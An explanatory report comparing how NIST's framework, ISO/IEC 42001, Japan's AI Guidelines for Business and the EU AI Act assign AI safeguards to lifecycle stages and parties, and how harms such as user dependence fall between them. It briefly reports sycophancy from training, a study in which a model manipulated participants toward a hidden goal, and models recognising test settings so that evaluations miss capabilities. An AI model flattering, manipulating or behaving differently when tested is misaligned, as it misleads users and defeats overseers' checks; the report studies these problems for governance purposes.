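# Assigning AI safeguards to lifecycle stages, and the harms that fall between them

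## Lifecycle stages, the parties involved and what a safeguard does

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Much of it is based on a system's lifecycle, from planning, training and testing to use and shutdown, with precautions needed at each stage. Governments and standards bodies have written frameworks that list the stages, the safeguards for each stage and who is responsible for each safeguard. The four that matter most here are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and the EU AI Act, which is the only binding law of the four.

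A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harm from an AI system. Many safeguards are stage-bound, meaning that one team designs them, carries them out and signs them off at a single stage. This works well enough when the harm appears at that stage, where the same team can see it, but less well when a product passes through several firms before anyone uses it, or when it behaves weeks into use in ways it never did in testing.

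### Models and systems

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train it by running large amounts of data through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the outputs improve. People interact with a system, which is the model plus the instructions, tools, filters, interface and data that make it usable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments with more than 100 contributing experts, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the same distinction, stating that a model needs further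 components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

The distinction matters for safety because the added parts change behaviour. The same model can be used in a tax helpline and a children's toy, with different instructions and filters and very different users. Testing the model alone provides some information about both products, but not enough to determine whether either is safe.

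### The stages and a safeguard for each

Other frameworks refer to the list of lifecycle stages from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers last revised in 2024, lists seven stages, and each stage has a typical safeguard.

1. Plan and design. The team decides what the system is for. A usage policy, the statement of what customers may and may not do with it, begins here, though customers first see it at release.
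2. Collect and process data. Developers filter harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.
3. Build a model or adapt an existing one. Safety training belongs here. In its commonest form, human annotators rate the model's answers, and the training procedure rewards the kinds of answer that they rate highly.
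4. Test, evaluate, verify and validate. Before release, testers measure what the model can do and attack it to see whether it will misbehave.
5. Deploy. Input and output filters screen what the user types and what the model returns, and block what the operator has ruled out.
6. Operate and monitor. Staff log incidents, watch for misuse and, if they are thorough, measure what the system does to the people who use it.
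7. Retire. The owner withdraws the system. EU law has two words for this. In the July 2026 text of the AI Act, which Eduverse reprints in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall returns, disables or takes out of service one that deployers already have.

Data filtering and safety training shape the weights, so their effects remain when someone else uses the model. Filters and monitoring run separately from the weights, so another firm that obtains only the weights has to build its own.

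NIST took its stages from a 2022 OECD classification scheme, which had no stage for retirement after operation. NIST says in *Audience* (2023), a chapter of its framework, that it altered the scheme slightly to stress testing throughout the lifecycle. The OECD warns that the stages often repeat and need not come in order. For example, a chatbot that its developer retrains every month is at several stages at once.

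The number of stages depends on what they are used for. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard behind ISO/IEC 42001, adds continuous validation and re-evaluation between operation and retirement. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) count 32 stages in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*. They start a new stage wherever there is a change in who could attack, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. For example, they separate training on example answers from training on human preferences because different people could corrupt each one. A firm that has marked "build the model" as complete on the OECD's list may have examined only one of the two.

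The same researchers sorted the provisions of the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 by stage. They found that provisions that produce evidence, such as documentation, logging and reporting, cluster around distribution and use. The decisions with the largest consequences (which data, what safety training, what limits on capability) come earlier, where regulators see least. This pattern comes from the researchers' own sorting and does not measure what firms do, but a separate count found a similar pattern. MIT's *AI lifecycle stages* describes using a language-model pipeline to check a large collection of AI governance documents against the six stages of the 2022 scheme. Mentions of risk were most frequent at deployment and operation, not data collection. Counting mentions is a crude measure, since a document can name a risk at deployment without requiring anything at that stage.

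### The parties and their names

The four recurring parties are the model developer, which trains the model; the product builder, which turns it into a product or service; the deployer, an organisation such as a bank, clinic or school that uses the product in its own work; and the end user, the person who interacts with the product. One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, fills at least the first two because it trains its models and also runs ChatGPT.

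The official texts have other names for them, and the names collide.

| Party | NIST | ISO/IEC | Japan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI development actors; "third-party entity" to a firm that buys the model | AI producer | AI developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Product builder | AI deployment actors, such as system integrators | AI provider | AI provider | Provider of an AI system; "downstream provider" |
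| Deployer | Operation and monitoring actors | AI customer | AI business user | Deployer |
| End user | End user | AI user or AI subject | Non-business user, if outside work | No defined role; "affected person" |

The matches are approximate. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* sorts people by the task they perform, so a single firm can appear in three rows. For the ISO column, Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide from a certification company, gives the example of a business that buys access to OpenAI's technology. The business is OpenAI's AI customer, and it becomes an AI provider too once it builds that technology into a service for its own clients. The term "AI user", for anyone who interacts with a system, comes from a companion ISO document that *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites.

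"Provider" causes the most confusion. The EU definition covers whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). This includes both the model developer and the product builder. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, use the word only for the product builder. The EU Act also defines a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a firm that integrates a model into a system (Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator).

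The meaning of "deployer" also varies. In EU law it means an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and it excludes people acting privately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also includes firms that put AI into products for customers. So a recommendation that "deployers should monitor for harm" may refer to a school or to the company that sold the school its app, and the two have very different means of acting on it.

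### What passes at a handoff

A handoff is the point at which a model or system, and some of the responsibility for it, passes from one party to another. The developer may give the builder access by accepting requests to a model on the developer's own servers or by publishing the weights for download. The developer can filter requests or cut off a customer while the model runs on its servers, but not once the customer has downloaded the weights. Documents describing what the model can do, where it fails and what tests it has been through should accompany access. Duties pass by contract or by law. When a system passes from product builder to deployer, the relevant document under EU law is the "instructions for use", which set out the system's intended purpose and proper use.

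Information should also travel back upstream. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asks developers to tell those downstream about intended uses. It asks the downstream firms to report their modifications and the system's actual effects so that the developer can adjust the system. Under the Japanese guidelines, the business user also tells the provider when conditions of use change. Incident reports and usage data are the obvious things to send. Without them, the party best able to retrain the model learns of a harm only through news reports, or not at all.

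This exchange is needed because no one in the chain has all the relevant knowledge. A firm that built a credit-scoring model for one bank knew what the bank would do with it, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that developers of general-purpose models can hardly foresee many of the final uses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the firms that adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and technically weaker than the developer. It calls these firms deployers, though many are product builders.

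Some commenters told NTIA that developers should answer for the result, because they make the critical early decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does. Others, including the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, preferred to hold the firms that put the model to use responsible, because its effects depend so much on context. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes instead that each party handle the risks for which it has, or could develop, the information and capability to act. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't make clear who should act when one firm has the information and another has the capability. In some settings, software vendors have pushed risk management onto their users, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. This leaves responsibility with people who have little practical control.

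### Emergent behaviour and manipulation

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed. It appears only when a model, its users, its tools and its setting come together, or when training has effects that the developers did not foresee. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, is the standard example of an unforeseen training effect. Human annotators like agreement, so training that rewards the answers they rate highly can also reward pandering. NIST places the detection of emergent properties in the operation stage, among the tasks of testers who keep working after release, but those testers may not have access to what they would need to see.

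Manipulation needs a definition because ordinary speech does not clearly separate it from persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons without hiding its purpose, and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers count this as a harm in itself, even if the person ends up no worse off, and treat bad outcomes as a separate harm.

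Their definition includes deliberate intent, which suits human manipulators better than AI products, because a product can exploit a lonely person's judgment without anyone at the firm intending it. For AI, it is more practical to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, and to treat intent as a separate question.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro while it pursued a hidden goal set by the researchers; a control group read information cards instead. Results differed between topics and countries. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Because the researchers assigned the goal,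 the experiments provide little evidence of how often manipulation happens in ordinary use. They do suggest that a developer cannot determine how a model will influence people by counting suspicious phrases in its output before release, because the effect depends on the person and the setting.

### Three ways a harm can escape

Sometimes no one is assigned to check for a harm. For example, the developer tests the model for dangerous knowledge and the builder tests the app for crashes and rude language, but neither tests how six months of daily use affects a person's habits. Such gaps are easier to miss when the boundaries between roles are unclear, because each firm can reasonably assume that another is responsible.

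In other cases the safeguard exists on paper, because a framework or contract names a responsible party, but that party cannot see the harm or cannot change what causes it. A clinic may have a duty to watch a diagnostic tool for errors but no access to its logs. A model developer may be able to retrain the model but never see the conversations where it fails.

A check can also come before the behaviour exists. Competent testers can truthfully report that they found nothing, because the behaviour needs real users, a tool connected later, or further training. NTIA accepts that nobody can identify every risk before deployment. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability that already exists.

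If no party is responsible for a harm, one has to be made responsible. If the responsible party can't prevent the harm, information or authority has to be transferred at the handoff. If a check was done too early, it has to be repeated later. A single harm can need all three repairs.

### The study companion

An invented product lets us compare the frameworks on equal terms. Firm A trains a general-purpose language model. Firm B builds it into a study-companion chatbot that helps with homework and chats in a friendly way. School C offers the chatbot to its pupils. In the table's terms, A is the model developer, B the product builder, C the deployer, and the pupils are the end users. Over time, without anyone at A, B or C planning it, some pupils come to depend on the chatbot and turn to it before they try a problem themselves or ask a teacher or a friend.

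## NIST and ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, so firms A, B and C could adopt either, both or neither. NIST's framework is a free catalogue of outcomes from which an organisation takes what it finds useful. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them.

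### Stages and actors in the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, contains two diagrams of the lifecycle. The first is a set of rings around a centre labelled "People & Planet". The inner rings show four "dimensions" of a system: its application context (what it is for and where it runs), its data and input, the AI model, and its task and output. The outer ring shows the lifecycle stages. Application context appears twice, once when a team plans the system and again when someone operates it.

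The second diagram shows the stages in a row and lists the people who act at each one. An appendix describes their tasks.

| Stage | Dimension | Who carries out the tasks | Testing work at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Application context | AI design actors, such as product managers, domain experts and lawyers | Checking the assumptions behind the design |
| Collect and process data | Data and input | AI design actors, such as data engineers and data providers | Checking data and measurements against the intended setting |
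| Build and use model | AI model | AI development actors, such as machine-learning experts | Validating and assessing the model |
| Verify and validate | AI model | Testers, preferably not the people who built the model | The same |
| Deploy and use | Task and output | AI deployment actors, such as system integrators | Testing integration, user experience and legal compliance |
| Operate and monitor | Application context | Operation and monitoring actors, such as system operators and auditors | Tracking incidents, detecting emergent properties, handling redress |

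Some tasks span every stage of the lifecycle. They include testing, human-factors work (studying how people interact with the system), buying models and services from outside, and oversight of the whole organisation by senior management and the board.

NIST's appendix groups people by task. It lists outside suppliers, which NIST calls third-party entities, under design and development, but not under deployment or operation and monitoring. Their definition makes them responsible for design and development tasks "in whole or in part". The lists are only illustrative, and nothing in them prevents a model developer from monitoring how its model behaves in customers' products. But a developer that checked the appendix for its duties after release would find none under the heading for third-party entities.

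### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The working part of the framework has four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

Govern covers the organisation's policies, training, appetite for risk and lines of accountability. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Govern 1.7 covers retiring systems safely, which partly makes up for the missing retirement stage in the diagrams.

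In the Map function, the organisation establishes the context by writing down what the system is for, who will use it, in what settings, and what could go wrong. It should then know enough to decide whether to build or deploy the system.

Measure covers testing and monitoring. The organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records which risks it will not or cannot measure. It tests the system under conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3) and monitors it in production (Measure 2.4).

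In the Manage function of NIST's framework, the organisation ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also prepares for incidents, including by arranging how to switch the system off.

The Measure function covers work both before and after release, so the functions are not equivalent to lifecycle stages. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), Govern applies throughout, while organisations can apply the other three to particular systems at particular stages. They can perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to set up Govern first and then start with Map.

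The functions also have no owners. Most subcategories describe an outcome but not who should achieve it. Under Manage 2.4, which covers switching off a system whose results do not match its intended use, "responsibilities are assigned and understood". A model developer can satisfy this by deciding who may withdraw the model, and a product builder by deciding who may take down the app. Both can do so without settling who acts when the model causes the app to misbehave. Govern 2.1 has the same limit because it concerns roles that are clear "throughout the organization", which covers only one organization at a time.

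NIST designed the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and to suit any organisation, sector or use. Instead of naming owners, NIST relies on a "sense of collective responsibility" among everyone involved. That may be a good attitude to encourage, but it gives an injured person nobody in particular to complain to.

### How risk changes along the chain

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that measuring a risk early in the lifecycle may give a different result from measuring it later, because some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts. Laboratory results may also differ from what happens in real settings, so a favourable test result may not hold after deployment.

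The developer of a pre-trained model and the organisation that puts it to a specific use also see its risks differently. The second organisation, which NIST calls a deployer (a term that here also covers a product builder), may not realise that its use brings risks the developer never considered. The two may use different metrics, and the developer may not disclose the ones it used.

In the introduction to Map, NIST notes that people in charge of one part of the lifecycle often lack "full visibility or control over other parts", and that later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. NIST says all the actors share responsibility for a trustworthy system and should each manage the risk in what they develop, deploy or use. This addresses attitude more than access, because a duty to manage a risk does not give a firm the right to see another firm's logs.

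The NIST framework also describes the problem of emergent behaviour clearly and addresses it in general terms. An appendix lists risks that are new or greater in AI than in ordinary software. These include the difficulty of predicting how the emergent properties of large pre-trained models will fail, and the risk that changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter performance. Three subcategories of the framework's Core apply to these risks. Under Measure 3.1, the organisation regularly looks for unanticipated and emergent risks, using the system's actual performance in use. Measure 3.2 covers risks for which no good metric exists yet. Manage 2.3 covers the response to a previously unknown risk once it is identified.

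In theory this sequence is workable, and it doesn't depend on testers finding everything before release. It does require evidence from real use to reach whoever can change the model. One manager can ensure this within a single company, but when different companies are involved, someone has to arrange it in advance.

NIST's framework also has limited authority. NIST states that using it will not by itself give organisations the right incentives. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable, so a developer and a builder can both follow the framework and still disagree about whether a harm is serious enough to act on.

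### Third parties and monitoring after release

Three of the 19 categories deal with other firms' components.

- Govern 6 is about policy. The organisation has procedures for risks from third parties, including infringement of their intellectual property (6.1), and contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems that it considers high-risk (6.2).
- Map 4 is about knowing what is inside the product. The organisation maps the technical and legal risks of each component (4.1) and records the internal controls it has for them (4.2).
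- Manage 3 is about keeping watch. The organisation regularly monitors third-party resources and applies controls to them (3.1), and its routine maintenance includes monitoring the pre-trained models it used in development (3.2).

All six subcategories are written for the buyer. A product builder that follows them will know which model it depends on and, if it rated that model high-risk, will have a plan for when it fails. The categories contain no matching set for the seller, which would cover tasks such as finding out what customers have built or checking that a warning reached them. The closest is Manage 1.4, under which an organisation documents the risks that remain after its own measures, for those who acquire its system and for end users. This document does hand over information about risks, but only what the seller knows when it writes it.

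Manage 4 covers the period after release. Under 4.1, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect and evaluate input from users, let people appeal or override results, respond to incidents and retire the system. Under 4.2, it builds improvements into updates. Under 4.3, it tells "relevant AI actors", including affected communities, about incidents and errors. A builder could reasonably count its model supplier among these actors, but the wording also allows it to decide that the supplier isn't relevant.

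### The generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the generative AI profile, lists twelve risks that such systems create or worsen and suggests specific actions under many of the Core's subcategories. It is more concrete than the original framework, and in places it addresses the points where one firm's work meets another's.

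One of the twelve risks, "value chain and component integration", arises because generative products combine datasets, models and software from many suppliers. Few firms can train a large model, so many products use the same few models. When a product fails, it may be hard to trace the fault to one component.

Several of the suggested actions follow from this. Organisations should reassess a third party's model after fine-tuning it and whenever they deploy it for a use the original tests did not cover. They should have warning systems that detect when a system has moved into a new domain where earlier assumptions may fail. They should also engage regularly with downstream actors to find unanticipated effects. This covers some of the seller's side, which is missing from the Core. In vendor contracts, they should look for clear assignment of liability and responsibility for incidents, ask for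 notice of serious ones, and watch for unusual terms that could "amplify or defer liability in unexpected ways".

The profile also lists, under each subcategory, the groups of actors whose tasks it concerns. Third-party entities appear under Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3. The list for Manage 4.1, on monitoring after release, includes deployment and operation actors, domain experts, human-factors specialists, end users and affected communities, but neither third-party entities nor AI development actors. Both are also missing from the list for Measure 3.2, where the profile suggests processes for identifying emergent risks. AI development actors are listed under Manage 4.2, on building improvements into updates, so the profile gives developers a role in changing the model but not in monitoring it in use.

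The profile says a little more about people's relations with AI than the 2023 framework does. It groups several problems under the unhelpful name "Human-AI Configuration": treating a system as though it were human, distrusting it without reason, deferring to it too readily, relying on it too much, and "emotional entanglement" with it. On over-reliance, it explains that people may come to defer to these systems as the technology grows more reliable, and may rate their output above that of other sources without good grounds. It has only one sentence on emotional entanglement, which says that it could harm people psychologically.

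Two suggested actions mention entanglement by name. One, part of the policy work before release, includes it among the psychological effects to consider when an organisation sets risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny a system gets. The other includes it among the things to consider when retiring a system, since some users may be attached to it. For the months or years in between, the profile offers only more general actions, such as tracking "the outcomes of human-GAI configurations" (GAI is generative AI) and recording where an interface presents the system as human. Its main action on post-release monitoring specifically mentions false statements, weapons information and cyber risks. A firm could diligently monitor a friendly chatbot for these without ever counting how many users had come to depend on it.

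The profile tags each action with the risks it addresses. The action on risk tiers names emotional entanglement but lacks the Human-AI Configuration tag, so anyone searching by that tag would miss it.

Part of the explanation is that the public working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, and the suggested actions mostly reflect those four subjects. NIST acknowledges in an appendix that current pre-deployment tests may be unsystematic or may not match the setting of use, and that gaps in measurement make it hard to estimate effects that build up over time. Dependence is one such effect. NIST suggests supplementing the tests with field tests and structured feedback from users, either of which would do more to reveal dependence than another benchmark.

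### Where the revision stands

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework remains the current text in late 2026, though the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as under revision. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), named for the agency's present term for AI, still listed the framework when the agency last edited the page on 30 September 2026.

NIST notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. This would mean rewriting Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, and shortening the list of people who take part in design, but it would leave the third-party categories as they are. NIST may make other changes at the same time.

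In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a framework profile on critical infrastructure. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to direct its AI work. ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same structure, so many firms are already familiar with it.

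The routine is a cycle called plan-do-check-act. When planning, the organisation decides which activities the management system will cover and identifies its role, such as AI producer, provider or customer. It adopts an AI policy and assesses its risks. It also assesses how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, separately from how they could affect the business. Then it chooses controls, the standard's word for safeguards, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A. In a statement of applicability, it records which controls it has adopted and which it has left out, with reasons for both.

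"Do" means putting this into practice and repeating the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. "Check" means monitoring, internal audits and a review by senior management. "Act" means correcting the problems the checks found, dealing with their causes and improving the system.

This cycle applies to the organisation rather than the AI product. An organisation might complete the cycle once a year while its chatbot receives a new model every few weeks. A significant change should trigger a new assessment, but the organisation decides what counts as significant, and a supplier's quiet update to a model may seem minor from outside.

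Two related standards describe the life of the product itself in more detail. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, lists eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Continuous validation is the ongoing testing of systems that keep learning in use, since earlier test results may no longer hold. Re-evaluation is a broader check of whether the system's objectives and requirements still make sense given how it has performed. ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, describes processes instead of stages. It adapts established standards for systems and software engineering and adds processes specific to AI, including data engineering and continuous validation. Because a process can run through several stages, this arrangement is less likely to imply that testing ends at release.

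### The controls in Annex A

Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups. Four of the groups bear most directly on stages and handoffs.

| Group | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| A.6, AI system life cycle | Sets objectives for responsible development; documents requirements and design; verifies and validates; plans deployment; monitors, repairs and updates the system in operation; keeps event logs, at least while the system is in use |
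| A.8, information for interested parties | Gives users the information they need; provides a way to report adverse effects; plans how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9, use of AI systems | Defines processes and objectives for responsible use; keeps use within the intended purpose and the accompanying documentation |
| A.10, third parties and customers | Allocates responsibilities; checks that suppliers fit its approach to responsible AI; takes customers' needs into account |

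Of these, A.6 is the most closely tied to lifecycle stages, since its controls follow a system from specification to logging. A.8 and A.9 apply on either side of the handoff, with the provider supplying documentation and the organisation that uses the system following it. This works for the risks that the documentation covers. If the provider never thought of dependence, the documentation won't cover it, and a customer that follows the documentation fully will still meet the control on intended use.

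The reporting channel in A.8 is meant to catch harms that the documentation didn't cover. It suits harms that people notice and resent, such as a wrong loan decision, but someone who has grown too fond of a chatbot is unlikely to report the attachment as a problem.

Control A.10.2 comes closest to addressing who is responsible. It requires the organisation to ensure that responsibilities across the life cycle are allocated among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. This goes further than NIST, because a certified firm that has adopted the control must be able to show an auditor that it has made the allocation. The accompanying guidance adds that if a supplier's components do not perform as intended or could have harmful effects, the organisation should require the supplier to take corrective action.

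The control doesn't specify who should get which responsibility. A builder could assign the monitoring of users' wellbeing to itself, to the model developer or to the school that bought the product, and any of these would count as an allocation. The standard has no test for whether the chosen party has the data or the technical means to do the job. A small builder also can't easily require a large model developer to do anything, whatever the guidance recommends.

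### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. Auditors first review the organisation's documents, then examine how it works in practice. They normally return each year for surveillance audits, and the certificate is due for renewal after three years.

The certificate attests that one organisation's management system met the requirements within a stated scope, which the organisation proposes. The scope might be the whole company, a single product line, or the AI services that one division sells to businesses. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website needs the scope statement to tell whether the audit included the product they are considering, and the statement of applicability, if the firm will share it, to tell which controls the firm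 left out.

Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 certification check that a firm assesses its risks by a sound procedure, acts on the results and corrects its mistakes. They do not set the acceptable level of harm, and they sample the firm's records without testing every system. The certificate therefore does not show that any particular model or product is safe, and a firm with good documentation can pass without being careful.

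The limits of certification matter more when several firms make one product. Suppose that a model developer, a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on the model, and a bank that uses the chatbot all hold valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The developer may have left out controls on use because it doesn't use the chatbot, and the builder may have left out controls on the original training data because it did no training. Each omission is reasonable for the firm that made it, but each auditor sees only one firm's contracts, records and allocation of responsibilities, and no auditor has the job of comparing the three allocations. If the builder assigns monitoring to the bank in its documents, and the bank assumes in its own that the builder does it, both firms might keep their certificates until something goes wrong.

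A thorough auditor could catch this by asking the builder for evidence that the bank had agreed, and the controls on suppliers and customers give auditors grounds to ask. But an agreement shows only that the parties have accepted their tasks. Someone would still have to check that the bank can see the conversations it has promised to monitor.

### The case for allocating by contract

Defenders of this approach reasonably reply that supply chains differ too much for a general rule. One bank trains its own fraud detector and runs it in-house. A shop sends customers' questions to a model on the developer's servers. A hospital downloads open weights and adapts them with its own records. The party best placed to monitor is different in each case, and a standard that always assigned monitoring to the model developer would be useless for the hospital, because the developer may not know the hospital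 is using its model. The firms know who holds the logs and who can change the model, so they can write a contract that reflects this, sets response times for incidents, and changes when the product does. A standard that an international committee had to revise for each new kind of product would always be behind.

This argument is persuasive for harms that both firms can identify when they sign a contract. If a chatbot may give wrong answers about bank fees, the builder and the bank can agree on who checks the answers, who corrects them and who pays. Such contracts are routine for other software, and the NIST profile's advice on vendor terms would improve many of them.

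It is weaker where the parties are unequal, because a small builder usually accepts a large developer's standard terms. Those terms may assign responsibility according to bargaining power rather than the ability to prevent harm.

Emergent behaviour is harder still, because the firms have to allocate responsibility for a harm that neither has foreseen. A contract can help a little if it assigns the search for unknown problems, gives one firm access to the other's usage data, and requires the developer to investigate what the builder reports. Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires these terms. The end users, who bear the harm if the terms are missing, take no part in the negotiation.

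## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are also voluntary and leave firms to settle many of their responsibilities by contract. Unlike NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, they sort duties by the kind of firm, with separate lists of tasks for firms that develop, provide or use AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued the current text, version 1.2, on 31 March 2026.

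### Soft law and the AI Promotion Act

The ministries first published the Guidelines in April 2024, merging three earlier sets of guidance on AI research, use and governance. They chose soft law, or non-binding guidance, because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed obligations might hold back innovation.

Since the Guidelines were issued, Japan has given them a legal context by passing the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which took full effect on 1 September 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's overview of Japanese AI law, only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles in substance addresses companies, and the Act contains no penalties. Article 13 provides for government guidance on the proper development and use of AI, and the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted that guidance in December 2025. The Guidelines for Business supply much of the practical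 detail. In its July 2026 AI plan, the government promises to review the system continually, including the Act, so all of this may change.

Article 7 concerns firms' duty to cooperate with public AI policy. *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the communications ministry's expert panels, records a disagreement about how binding that duty is. The government has described it as a duty to make an effort, but Hirano, who chairs the panel on AI governance, pointed out that under the article firms "must" cooperate, while citizens and research institutions need only try to.

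The Guidelines could also matter in court. Another panel member, Kozuka, argued that negligence depends on the steps a developer took, and that a developer who followed a socially accepted procedure, which Kozuka considers the developers' part of the Guidelines to be, should not count as negligent. Hirano added that Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence, so judges apply general social standards, which the Guidelines may come to shape. Kitahama's *The "AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)" for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, says that if a firm neglects risk analysis and an AI agent then causes an accident, the neglect may help to establish the firm's liability.

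These are lawyers' predictions, and few precedents exist to test them. If they are right, it matters a good deal which duties the ministries list for each kind of firm and which they leave out.

### Three actors and ten principles

The three actors are the AI developer, the AI provider and the AI business user, which correspond roughly to the model developer, product builder and deployer. If a business user's AI might affect people outside the business, the ministries ask the user to try to prevent unexpected disadvantages for those people.

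The Guidelines define "non-business users" as anyone who uses AI outside work, and anyone who benefits or suffers from a company's AI without using it. The Guidelines are not addressed to them or to data suppliers. The ministries describe what firms should do for non-business users but give these users no duties, although they warn in a footnote that non-business users may be harmed if they ignore a business user's instructions.

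All three actors should follow ten common principles. Each firm should put seven of them into practice itself: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect firms to work with wider society on the other three: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

Parts 3 to 5 then add duties for each actor. The developer's fall into three stages:

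- During data preprocessing, it collects training data lawfully, controls access to the data and checks for bias.
- During development, it sets performance requirements for both expected and unexpected conditions, builds in security, and keeps records because performance may change once people use the system.
- After development, it follows new methods of attack, informs the other firms and documents how it built the system.

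The guidelines assign two stages to the provider, implementing the system and running the service, but only one to the business user, "when using AI systems and services". The business user's part takes up barely two pages, so there is less guidance as the product gets closer to the public.

### The dash in Table 1

Table 1 of the Guidelines summarizes the common principles alongside each actor's extra duties. The number of entries in each cell shows where the ministries thought they needed to be specific.

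| Common principle | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | – | – | – |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fairness | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy protection | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Education and literacy | – | – | – |
| Fair competition | – | – | – |
| Innovation | 1 | – | – |

The dashes for education and competition are unsurprising because firms share that work with society. The human-centric row is harder to explain, because the ministries call this principle the foundation for everything else.

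One of the principle's six parts concerns AI that manipulates decisions and emotions. Firms should not develop, provide or use AI to manipulate people's decisions, perceptions or emotions, or on the premise of controlling them without their awareness. They should take countermeasures against heavy dependence on AI, such as automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. They should also watch for filter bubbles and handle AI output with care where it could affect elections or community decisions.

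A firm violates the instruction against manipulation only if it intends to manipulate people. (The EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems by law.) The instruction on dependence also covers unintended effects. But to counter dependence, the ministries suggest training in the limits of AI and thinking independently before approving an AI's judgment. These measures would help a loan officer who reviews automated recommendations, but not someone who relies on a chatbot for company.

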